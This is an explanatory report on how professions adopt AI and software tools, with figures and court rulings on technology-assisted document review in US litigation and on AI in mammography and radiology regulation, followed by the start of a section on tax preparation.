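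Doubt that is justified should fade when good evidence answers it. A forecaster can ask professionals in advance which result would change their minds, such as a trial in their own hospital showing that the tool misses fewer cancers than they do. If the trial succeeds and most of them start to use the tool, doubt was probably the main obstacle. If they raise a new objection instead, that explanation becomes less likely, although a good trial can still leave real questions about rare cases or later versions of the software.

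Culture is the easiest explanation to overuse because it can account for almost anything. It deserves the most weight when professionals don't use a tool that is accurate, easy to check and quick to use, and that would save them time without reducing their income. For example, a lawyer on a fixed fee might refuse to let AI produce a first draft. If culture is the cause, use should depend on whether respected colleagues have started, and it should differ between people who trained at different times.

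The dates in a forecast depend on whether fees or professional habits are the main obstacle to adoption. With careers of about 40 years, retirement replaces roughly 2.5% of a profession each year, or a quarter in a decade. A habit that changed only as people retired would therefore take decades to disappear, though colleagues and employers can speed up the change. A payer can change its fees from one year to the next, so if fees are the main obstacle, the forecast should allow for years of low use followed by a sudden jump.

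## Document review in litigation

American courts have allowed lawyers to use machine learning to sort documents for lawsuits since 2012. Yet eDiscovery Today's *The 2026 State of the Industry Report is out!* (2026) found that only 34.4% of the practitioners it surveyed used the technology in all or most of their cases. Because each step can be dated from court opinions and surveys, this history shows unusually clearly how much changes when a procedural barrier is removed.

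In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery (or e-discovery when the documents are electronic). A company accused of fraud might have to search a million emails for everything about one deal. Its lawyers hand over the responsive documents, meaning those that fit the request, and hold back privileged ones, such as confidential legal advice. Traditionally, lawyers read the documents one by one.

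Federal rules require a lawyer to certify that the search for documents was reasonable, and they treat an incomplete answer as a failure to answer. They also require courts to limit discovery when the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The rules don't prescribe a search method, so lawyers could always use software legally. The barrier to adoption was the risk that a judge would reject the results after the client had paid for them.

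### How the software works

Recall and precision measure the quality of a search. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the search finds, and precision is the share of the documents it finds that are responsive. *An Uncommon Task* (2022) explains that the organisers of the main tests of legal search prioritised recall because requests often demand "all" the evidence on a subject.

Technology-assisted review (TAR), also called predictive coding, typically has four steps:

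1. Lawyers read a first batch of documents, the seed set, and code each one as responsive or not.
2. The software trains on those decisions, learning which words and other features distinguish the two groups.
3. It ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be responsive. Lawyers code more of them, often starting at the top, and the software retrains on their answers.
4. When new batches contain few responsive documents, the lawyers stop and check a random sample of what they haven't read, the validation sample.

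The cost of a review depends largely on when the reviewers stop. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) describes the problem as reaching a target recall while reading as little as possible.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 emails. Its lawyers read the 100,000 that the software ranks highest and find 40,000 responsive ones. They then read a random 2,000 of the other 900,000 and find 20 more, or 1%. This suggests that about 9,000 responsive emails remain unread:

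recall = 40,000 ÷ (40,000 + 9,000) ≈ 82%

The estimate is rough because the sample contained only 20 hits. The number of missed emails could plausibly be anywhere from 5,500 to 13,900, which puts recall between 74% and 88%. The estimate also depends on the lawyers having coded every email correctly. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says that vendors and commentators have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately sampling can measure recall.

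### Evidence against the older methods

Before TAR, lawyers with too many documents to read used keyword searches. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested these searches on just under 40,000 documents that a company needed to defend a large lawsuit. Two of the company's lawyers wrote 51 requests, and paralegals who knew the case searched until the lawyers were satisfied that they had at least 75% of the relevant documents.

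On average, the searches found 20% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron looked for missed documents by sampling the parts of the database most likely to contain them, so the true figure could be even lower. The paralegals had to guess which words appeared in the relevant documents, and they often guessed wrong. But the results looked good to the lawyers, because 79% of the documents found were relevant and the lawyers never saw the ones that were missed.

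That study showed the weakness of keywords, but many lawyers still regarded reading every document as the gold standard. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) challenged that view with data from a 2009 exercise at the Text Retrieval Conference, run by a US government standards agency. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron for documents that matched mock requests. Law students and professional review lawyers separately coded samples by hand, and a senior lawyer settled disputes over the coding. The paper compared the hand coding with the results of two teams that used TAR, one from the search company H5 and one from the University of Waterloo.

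| Subject of request | TAR recall | Manual recall | TAR precision | Manual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
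| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

Technology-assisted review (TAR) was clearly more precise than manual review. The difference in average recall was not statistically significant, and it came entirely from two requests. On the other three, manual review averaged 78% recall and TAR 74%. The saving in labour was much clearer, since the TAR teams read only 1.9% of the collection on average.

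The comparison has several weaknesses. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven teams because they expected those two to do best, and Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entry. They corrected their significance tests for this choice, but the results still show what expert teams can do, not what a typical law firm would get from a commercial product. People also read every document that Waterloo submitted, so the study didn't test software working alone. The answer key may also have been biased, because it started from the manual reviewers' decisions, which the teams could appeal but the reviewers could not defend. Grossman and Cormack reply that the errors nobody appealed mostly made manual review look better than it was.

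The argument continued for a decade. Grossman and Cormack (2021) alleged a material error in a 2020 article that defended the superiority of human attorneys. They also cited research showing that when people screen the software's selections, precision rises but recall falls. The safest reading of the 2011 study is that a well-run TAR process can find about as many responsive documents as manual review with a small fraction of the reading.

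### Three rulings by one judge

A court accepted TAR less than a year after the study appeared. In February 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in Manhattan, approved its use in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, an employment discrimination case. His opinion, as excerpted in Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations*, cites their 2011 article and gives the aim as higher recall and precision at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. The lag was probably short partly because Peck already knew the research. Grossman and Cormack thank him in the 2011 article for comments on a draft.

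In March 2015, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, a dispute between mining companies, Peck wrote that it was now settled law that courts would let a party use TAR if it wanted to. He also warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review, because arguments about TAR could cost more than it saved.

In *Hyles v. New York City*, decided in August 2016, the plaintiff wanted the city to use TAR, but the city preferred keywords. Peck thought TAR would generally be better and cheaper but refused to impose it, since the party producing the documents is normally entitled to choose how to search for them. He added that refusing to use TAR might eventually become unreasonable, but was not yet. After *Hyles*, lawyers were allowed to use TAR but faced little legal risk if they didn't.

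One magistrate judge's opinions don't bind other courts, so "permission" in 2012 meant a persuasive precedent rather than a national rule.

### Why permission was not enough

Lawyers who chose TAR could still expect an argument with the other side. In *Da Silva Moore* the defendants had agreed to show the plaintiffs the non-privileged documents they used to train the software, and later opponents could ask for the same. By 2015 courts were split on whether to force a party to disclose its seed set of training documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* criticises the idea that TAR needs validation but keyword searches and manual review don't. Lawyers could therefore avoid a dispute by using keyword searches or manual review, because nobody would measure the errors.

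An opponent can't forbid TAR but can make it slow and expensive to use. In the *2025 Artificial Intelligence Report*, a survey for the consultancy Secretariat and the e-discovery association ACEDS, Finkelman (2025) asked what impeded agreements on using TAR. Respondents most often named attorney education (62%), followed by the opposing party's objections (42%). Only 20% named court rulings.

Many cases are also too small for technology-assisted review (TAR) to save time. Suppose the software takes 60 hours to set up, train and validate, then spares lawyers from reading 80% of the documents, which they read at 50 an hour. With 3,000 documents, TAR saves 48 hours of reading, less than the 60 hours of preparation. With 500,000, it saves 8,000 hours. The break-even point under these assumptions is 3,750 documents. *A Reflection on eDiscovery Today's 2026 State of the Industry Report* (Fong,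 2026) quotes Judge Xavier Rodriguez, who points out that most American lawsuits have lower stakes than the big cases that dominate discussion of e-discovery. A forecast that set the ceiling for TAR at 100% of cases would therefore have been too high.

Hourly billing also gave law firms a reason to keep reading documents themselves. Habit probably mattered too, and Blair and Maron's experiment suggests it was hard to break because lawyers who used keywords got mostly relevant documents and no sign that any were missing. The surveys can't show how much each of these obstacles contributed.

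### Slow growth after 2012

The trade blog eDiscovery Today surveys its readers every year on how often they use predictive coding. Reed Smith's *State of the E-Discovery Industry* gives the 2022 results, and the blog published later results in posts such as *2023 State of the Industry Report is Out!* (2023) and *2024 State of the Industry Report is Out!* (2024).

| Edition | Use it in all or most cases | Use it in very few or none |
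|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 27% (half of cases or more) | 27% |
| 2023 | 29.2% | 35.4% |
| 2024 | 30.1% | 27.8% |
| 2025 | 30.8% | 24.9% |
| 2026 | 34.4% | 26.9% |

From 2023 to 2026, the first figure rose by less than two percentage points a year. This trend is uncertain because, with about 550 respondents a year, the rise from 2025 to 2026 could be due to chance. In 2026, 37.4% of respondents worked for software or service providers and 30.1% for law firms, so the figure for all litigators is probably lower.

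IPRO, ZyLAB, and ACEDS's *2021 State of AI and Technology Adoption in eDiscovery* (2021) reports a far higher figure for a different question, with 81% of 184 practitioners regularly using TAR. Regular users may use it in only a minority of their cases, such as the largest ones. IPRO and ZyLAB sold e-discovery software.

The dates give these lags:

| Step | Date | Time since the 2011 study |
|---|---|---|
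| Blair and Maron show how much keyword searches miss | March 1985 | 26 years before |
| Grossman and Cormack publish their comparison | Spring 2011 | – |
| *Da Silva Moore* permits TAR | February 2012 | Under 1 year |
| *Rio Tinto* describes permission as settled | March 2015 | About 4 years |
| *Hyles* declines to compel TAR | August 2016 | Over 5 years |
| About 27% use it in at least half of their cases | 2022 | About 11 years |
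| 34.4% use it in all or most cases | January 2026 | Nearly 15 years |

Nearly 14 years after *Da Silva Moore*, TAR was still not in common use, if common use means that half of practitioners use it in most of their cases. A forecaster could have predicted the ruling correctly and still been badly wrong about how widely TAR would be used.

### Generative AI's faster start

With generative AI, a lawyer can describe the request in ordinary language and have a model judge each document, without first coding a seed set. LawNext's *Report Shows 37% of E-Discovery Professionals Now Using AI* (2025) covers a survey of 299 legal professionals by Everlaw, an e-discovery software company. The share actively using generative AI rose from 12% to 37% in two years. Everlaw also reports that more than half of those users, or about a fifth of all respondents, used it at least weekly.

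The 37% counts everyone who uses generative AI at all, so it isn't directly comparable with TAR's 30.8% in the same year, which comes from a stricter question. On that question, generative AI was well behind TAR. BARBRI's *Three Years In, Has Generative AI Made a Meaningful Contribution to E-Discovery?* reports that just over 12% of eDiscovery Today's respondents in the 2025 edition used generative AI in all or most of their cases, and 64% used it in very few or none.

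The 2026 figures also depend heavily on the question asked. Secretariat (2026) surveyed people across the legal industry, while ComplexDiscovery's *From deployment to discipline* (2026) asked about organisations in e-discovery.

| What the 2026 survey counted | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People who used generative AI in the past year | Secretariat | 91% |
| Organisations deploying it in their operations or products | ComplexDiscovery | 69% |
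| Practitioners applying it to document review in actual cases | Fong | 66% |
| Practitioners using it in all or most of their cases | eDiscovery Today | 17.7% |

ComplexDiscovery's figure was 39% in autumn 2024, but the 2026 survey had only 49 respondents, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. The last row is the best comparison with TAR. On that measure, generative AI gained five to six points in a year, about three times TAR's recent pace. If both continued at these rates, generative AI would catch up around 2030, though two surveys are a weak basis for a trend.

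Better accuracy does not obviously explain the difference. A case study for the law firm Redgrave reported 87.7% recall for Relativity's generative tool, aiR, against 64.4% for a review that used Relativity's older machine learning. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) found that the two results were not comparable, because human reviewers had the final say on the older system's selections but did not check the generative tool's. When both methods have the same human check, or neither has one, the differences in effectiveness "essentially vanish".

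Even the original figures were less one-sided than the headlines. The generative tool's precision was 28.6%, against 39.2% for the older method. The F1 score, which combines recall and precision and lies closer to the lower of the two, comes to 43% for the generative tool and 49% for the older one. A lawyer who cares mainly about recall might still prefer the generative tool's result, but could also have got higher recall from the older system by accepting more irrelevant documents.

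### Do clients explain the difference?

Clients have a financial motive to want their lawyers to use generative AI, and client demand is a popular explanation for why the technology is spreading faster. A director at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told BARBRI that generative tools had saved an estimated $5 million or more on one matter. Bloomberg Government's *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks* (2026) reports that 64% of in-house litigation departments used customised generative AI, up three percentage points in a year. But a company that uses AI internally doesn't necessarily ask its outside lawyers to do so.

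Other evidence weakens the case that clients are driving adoption. In Finkelman's survey, 21% named client objections as a barrier to using more AI. Bloomberg Law's *2026 State of Practice* (2026) found that four in ten law firm respondents worked at firms that never disclosed attorneys' AI use on client bills, which would be odd if most clients were asking firms to use AI. BRG's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Survey 2024* (2024) cites its 2022 survey's finding that law firms were driving adoption of the previous generation of tools.

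In ComplexDiscovery's survey, only 6% of respondents named cost savings as the main benefit of generative AI, down from 18% a year earlier. This counts against the idea that firms adopt AI because clients demand lower bills. But 49% named better service and 29% named competitive advantage, and firms may want these because they expect clients to notice. Competition for clients could therefore drive adoption even if no client asks for AI.

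There is at least as much evidence that convenience drives adoption. In the Everlaw survey, according to Legal Tech Monitor, people with cloud-based e-discovery software were three times as likely to use generative AI as those who ran the software on their own computers. The AI may have been added to a product that many cloud users already had. But cloud users may also be more interested in new technology, so the comparison doesn't prove that access caused the use.

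Lawyers can also use generative AI in ways that need nobody else's consent. Fong reports that 65.8% of respondents to the 2026 eDiscovery Today survey used it to summarise documents and 52.4% used it for case strategy. Opponents have little reason to object to a summary that stays inside the law firm, but they have good reason to question software that decides which documents to hand over. Respondents still named defensibility and a lack of case law among the obstacles, so generative AI may lead to the same disputes as TAR when lawyers rely on it to decide what to hand over.

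None of these surveys asked lawyers whether a client's request had led them to use generative AI on a particular case. A firm could test the claim by using its own records to compare AI use in similar cases for clients who had asked for it and clients who hadn't. If use were about the same in both groups, direct requests could not explain much of the growth.

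## Radiology

Lawyers earned nothing extra for using technology-assisted review, and it spread slowly even after judges accepted it. By contrast, Medicare paid more when American radiologists used an early form of AI for breast screening, and in seven years its use grew from almost none to about three-quarters of Medicare screening mammograms. Large studies later found that it didn't make radiologists' readings more accurate.

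### Computer-aided detection in mammography

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray used to look for cancer in women without symptoms. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on the image, and a radiologist decides whether any need a closer look. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the software in 1998. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, trials had suggested that radiologists read mammograms more accurately with it.

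Approval alone led to little use of computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms were read with CAD in 2001. Medicare began to pay extra for CAD that year and raised the amount in 2002. From March 2003 it paid $19.13 per mammogram for CAD, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). Only $3.31 of that was for the physician's work, and the rest covered technical costs such as equipment.

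*How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) used Medicare bills to track later use of the technology. The table combines the paper's counts with those of Lehman and colleagues.

| Year | Screening mammograms read with CAD | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Under 5% | United States |
| 2004 | 39% | Medicare patients |
| 2008 | 74% | Medicare patients |
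| 2012 | At least 83% | Patients in a research consortium |

If growth was steady between 2004 and 2008, CAD adoption passed 50% in 2005, seven years after approval and four years after Medicare began paying for it.

The evidence against CAD built up while its use was still growing. Mousa describes a study of about 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002, in which clinics that adopted CAD did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. NEJM Clinician summarises a later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres. At the centres that adopted CAD, the share of women called back for more tests rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, while the share of cancers caught stayed the same.

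Both of those studies covered the early years of CAD, when radiologists were still learning to use it and often read mammograms on film. Lehman and colleagues therefore looked only at digital mammograms, comparing 495,818 read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

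CAD produced so many false marks that radiologists had to ignore nearly every mark it made. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even on the most optimistic estimate, it would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women and put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their images. Radiologists may also have relied on it too much when it marked nothing. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa cites, specialists using CAD found barely half of the cancers in a set of films, while another group found 68% in the same films without it.

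The history of computer-aided detection (CAD) suggests that payment can lead radiologists to adopt a tool that does not work. Radiologists barely used CAD in the three years when it was approved but not yet paid for. By 2008, private offices used it for 81% of Medicare screening mammograms and hospitals for 70%. This small gap fits the payment explanation, because a radiologist who owns the office usually collects the technical fee as well as the professional fee. The history doesn't prove that payment was the cause, because digital mammography was spreading in the same years and made the software easier to use. Some radiologists may also have feared a lawsuit over a cancer that CAD would have marked.

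Medicare stopped paying separately for computer-aided detection (CAD) in 2018, when it adopted billing codes that cover a mammogram with or without the software. AMA CPT Assistant's *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016) explains that the American Medical Association, which writes the codes, combined them because radiologists now typically used CAD. But according to MDedge, Joshua Fenton, a physician who studied CAD, had urged Congress in 2015 to end Medicare coverage because the software didn't work. The new codes also removed the best record of CAD use, since bills no longer show whether the radiologist used it.

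### What the FDA asks of software that reads alone

A company that wants to sell assistive imaging software only has to show the FDA that it performs as well as a product already on the market. Mousa explains that autonomous software must also detect scans it can't handle, such as a blurred image or one from an unusual scanner, and leave them unread. The FDA is stricter with autonomous software because a fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. A company that retrains its model may need a new approval, so products in hospitals tend to lag behind the best models.

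Mammography has further barriers. Federal quality standards require a qualified physician to interpret the exam. Medicare's definition of a screening mammogram also "includes a physician's interpretation of the results", as quoted in the American College of Radiology's *Breast Imaging Frequently Asked Questions Update 2019* (2019). A company could win FDA authorisation for software that reports mammograms by itself and still be unable to replace the radiologist lawfully or get Medicare to pay for the exam. A forecast of autonomous mammography in the United States should therefore treat FDA authorisation, permission under the quality standards and Medicare payment as separate steps.

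The American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America opposed autonomous reading in 2020. They argued that AI's performance could vary from site to site, and good evidence supports this. According to Mousa, a tool's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. Scanners and record-keeping differ, and training data often leave out awkward or ambiguous images. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding. Among models from 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

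This is a strong reason for each hospital to test a tool on its own past scans before using it, but a weaker reason to require a physician to read every normal scan forever. If a tool passed that test every year, lost fees would become a more plausible explanation for continued opposition.

### Over a thousand tools

Radiology has far more AI products than any other specialty. RT Medical counts 1,164 radiology devices among the 1,524 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of March 2026. The FDA's list had reached 1,614 devices by its September update, according to IntuitionLabs, so radiology probably accounts for more than 1,200.

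These numbers are a poor measure of how much reading AI can do. Allyn quotes an FDA official who explains that the radiology devices include software for taking the image, outlining organs, measuring them and sorting urgent cases, as well as software that helps interpret scans. Most interpretation tools look for one condition in one type of scan. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but a minority of American imaging. A radiologist who wanted AI help with a full day's work would need dozens of separate tools.

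Few of the products have good evidence that they help patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025, in all specialties. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been studied for outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. The search may have missed some studies, but even if it had missed nine out of ten devices studied for such outcomes, they would make up only about 2% of those cleared.

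According to a 2024 estimate, 48% of radiologists used some form of AI in their practice. That figure is probably too low for late 2026. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that 81% of physicians in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey used AI. But that survey covers all specialties and includes uses such as writing up notes, so its result can't replace the figure for radiologists. Because the tools cover so few kinds of scan, the adoption share must be lower than the share of radiologists who ever use AI, unless those who use it read far more scans than their colleagues.

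In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents piloting or deploying AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. Licensing rules can't explain this low rate, because radiologists may use cleared assistive tools without further permission.

### The Swedish screening trial

Newer AI for mammography has not failed as CAD did. The best evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. Its main results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues.

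Swedish programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer, assigned each exam to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial tested AI as an aid to radiologists.

The detection rates below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. The other results come from Gommers and colleagues.

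| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row is an important check on the others because finding more cancers at screening is not always a benefit. Some would never have caused harm. If AI catches dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should turn up between screenings. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. It showed that screening with AI caught more cancers and was about as safe as screening by two radiologists, but it did not show that AI reduced the number of cancers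 found between screenings.

AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%. When two radiologists read each mammogram, 1,000 mammograms take 2,000 readings, and a 44% cut brings that down to 1,120. Without autonomous AI, a radiologist still has to read each mammogram, so the largest possible reduction is 50%, and the Swedish system achieved most of it.

An American clinic can't expect the same saving. One radiologist normally reads each mammogram there, so AI would have to speed up or replace that reading rather than remove a second one. American radiologists also call back about 84 of every 1,000 healthy women, based on the specificity that Lehman and colleagues found, compared with 15 in the Swedish trial. AI might help reduce the American number, but the Swedish trial can't show by how much, because its rate was so much lower to begin with.

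Trials in real screening programmes are especially valuable because test sets can make AI look better than it is. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of 16 studies that compared AI with radiologists. AI was more accurate than radiologists reading a prepared set of mammograms for a study, but about as accurate as radiologists' original readings for consecutive screening patients.

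### Autonomous reading in Europe

Companies selling medical devices in the European Union need a CE mark, which certifies that a product meets EU requirements. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit got one for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. On September 2, 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced the first such certificate for mammograms.

Vara's software is certified to report a mammogram without a radiologist if it classifies the exam as clearly normal. At least one radiologist reads each remaining exam. The certificate covers only organised screening programmes, so it excludes women who see a doctor about a lump. A monitoring system tracks each site's results and equipment, and returns all reading to radiologists if the figures move outside set limits.

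This could save much more labour than the system in the Swedish trial. If the software cleared 600 out of 1,000 mammograms and two radiologists read the other 400, readings would fall by 60%, from 2,000 to 800. The potential is large because Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal. The risk is that nobody will open the image of a woman whose cancer the software missed. Her cancer might not be found until she developed symptoms or had her next screening, so monitoring would be slow to detect such errors.

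The evidence for Vara's autonomous use is also indirect. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the company's main study did not test autonomous use. Radiologists still read all of the mammograms in the study, which covered 463,094 women in Germany. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. But they chose when to use the AI, so the women in the two groups may have differed.

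Neither certificate shows how many scans AI reports by itself. Vara announced that its software had a share of more than 50% of Germany's organised screening, with over 250,000 exams a month. A post by its chief executive put the share above 60%, and the company's newsletter page gave about 50% and 150,000 exams. These figures cover the use of Vara's software in general, which so far has been assistive, so they don't measure adoption of autonomous reading.

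That share was probably close to zero in late 2026. Vara itself wrote that screening programmes would not adopt autonomous triage "tomorrow". AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* notes that availability depends on national guidelines, and some of these still bar autonomous triage. From August 2028 the EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of AI in medical devices, a requirement Vara hopes to meet with its monitoring system.

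Oxipit's certificate is a better guide to timing because it is now four years old. The company's software has not become the usual way to report normal chest X-rays anywhere in Europe, and reliable public counts of the X-rays it clears are hard to find. A forecaster who expected adoption as soon as the software was certified would have been at least four years too early. Two products are a very small reference class, but autonomous retinal screening also started slowly in the United States.

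### Hospital executives and draft reports

In 2026 some American hospital executives said publicly that they wanted AI to read some scans in place of radiologists, and radiologists objected. Hospitals that can't fill their radiology posts, or pay a lot to fill them, would save money and shorten their queues if software cleared the normal scans.

But the executives cannot adopt autonomous software on their own. The FDA would have to authorise it for autonomous use, and a malpractice insurer would have to cover it despite the industry's new exclusions. For mammograms, the federal government would also have to change its rule on who may interpret them. The executives' statements are good evidence that hospitals would buy an autonomous product if they could. Forecasters should therefore expect such a product to spread faster after authorisation, but should change their estimate of when authorisation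 will come only slightly.

Software that drafts reports has an easier path. In June 2026 the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to First Read, a product from the imaging company Aidoc that analyses chest X-rays and drafts preliminary report text (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and faster review. It does not allow the company to sell the product, so it should not count as approval in a question about whether the FDA has "approved" report-drafting AI.

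AI that drafts reports could affect a radiologist's day more than another tool for finding strokes, because it covers the whole image and replaces dictation, which radiologists do for almost every scan. The radiologist still signs the report and usually keeps the fee. But drafting raises the danger seen with CAD, since a radiologist who starts from a fluent draft may look less carefully for what it omits.

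The FDA is still deciding how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess their risks before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA 2026). A discussion paper is an early step in making rules. It makes new standards likely, but doesn't show whether they will be stricter or looser than the current ones.

### Jobs, pay and the number of scans

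Radiologists have so far done well in the labour market, despite Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training them. American diagnostic radiology programmes offered 1,208 training positions in 2025, a record and 4% more than the year before. Vacancy rates were also at a record high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, making radiology the second-highest-paid specialty.

That income was 48% higher than in 2015, but US consumer prices rose by about 35% over the same period, so radiologists earned only about a tenth more after inflation. The increase is still a clear sign that AI had not reduced demand for them, though it is much less dramatic than the 48% figure.

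The number of training positions is weaker evidence of future demand for radiologists than it may seem. Radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so those who start in 2025 will begin to practise around 2030. Hospitals may offer these positions because they expect to need more radiologists, but they also get several years of relatively cheap work from trainees. The limited number of positions also helps explain radiologists' high pay, because hospitals can't quickly train more when they have a shortage.

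The number of scans can grow quickly when radiologists can read them faster. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. Within a year of the change at Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans. The hospital laid off no radiologists. Across the United States, the typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient admitted from an emergency department fell from 84 hours to 35, and doctors ordered more scans at each visit. From 2000 to 2008, imaging per insured patient rose by 60%.

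Digital images don't explain all of the growth, which had other causes such as faster scanners and new medical uses for them. The growth also happened nearly two decades ago, and insurers that now require approval before an expensive scan could keep demand from growing as freely.

### Why AI has not replaced radiologists

Mousa attributes the continued demand for radiologists to technical limits, legal and insurance rules, and the other work radiologists do. Mousa also argues that reading scans faster may increase demand for them. These explanations apply to different outcomes, so they don't all compete.

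Rules are the main reason that American radiologists still read normal scans. While the law requires a physician to interpret mammograms, no hospital can find out whether software could safely clear them in routine use. But removing one rule has not been enough in Europe, where Oxipit has had permission for four years without transforming how chest X-rays are read. This suggests that professional guidelines, payment, liability or doubts about the software would also delay American hospitals after FDA authorisation.

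The rules allow assistive AI, so technical limits better explain its patchy use. A tool that covers one condition and produces many false alarms may take more time than it saves. This explanation has weakened as the technology has improved. The MASAI trial showed that AI can work well in a real screening programme, and software that drafts a report for the whole image would remove the need for dozens of separate tools. A forecast that extended the slow progress of 2017 to 2024 would miss those changes.

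Radiologists' other duties limit how many of their jobs AI can replace, even if it reads scans well. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised exams, taught trainees and discussed results with other doctors. If AI halved the reading time, a radiologist would need 18% less time per scan and could handle about 22% more scans. The number of radiologists would fall only if demand grew by less than that. If demand grew as fast as it did from 2000 to 2008, it would rise by 22% in three to four years.

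The result is very different for radiologists who work remotely and do little except read scans. A commenter on Mousa's article doubted that the 2012 study represents them, and it probably doesn't. If reading takes 90% of their time, halving it would let each handle about 82% more scans. If demand grew at the same pace as before, it would take about ten years to catch up. Forecasters should therefore treat remote reading companies separately from hospital departments, where AI is likely to affect employment later than at those companies.

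Growing demand caused by AI is the least convincing explanation for what has happened so far. AI could increase the number of scans by making them cheaper to read, but there is little sign nationally that it has made them cheaper. An ageing population and new uses for scans could have kept radiologists busy without AI. The experience with digital images makes a similar effect from AI plausible in the future, but high pay in 2025 is not evidence that it has begun.

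The most informative new evidence would come from a large American or European health system that let software report normal scans without a radiologist for a full year and published the share of scans the software cleared. Radiologists' pay and job numbers would change later, after hospitals had worked through their backlogs and vacancies, so employment would probably not fall until several years after autonomous reading had become common.

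## Tax preparation

Most Americans who prepare tax returns for a living need no licence. They need only register for an identification number with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to prepare federal returns for a fee. Companies may also sell tax preparation software directly to the public. Software has taken over the arithmetic, but professionals still file more than half of all electronic returns. This suggests that licences are not the main thing keeping professionals in work.

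### Who may prepare a return

Preparing a return is different from representing a client in a dispute such as an audit, which the IRS reserves mainly for attorneys, certified public accountants and enrolled agents. Enrolled agents qualify by passing an IRS exam or having worked for the agency. Most paid preparers hold none of these credentials and many have no formal training, according to the *Annual Report to Congress* (2026) by ETAAC, a committee that advises the IRS on electronic filing. A few states, such as Oregon, license preparers.

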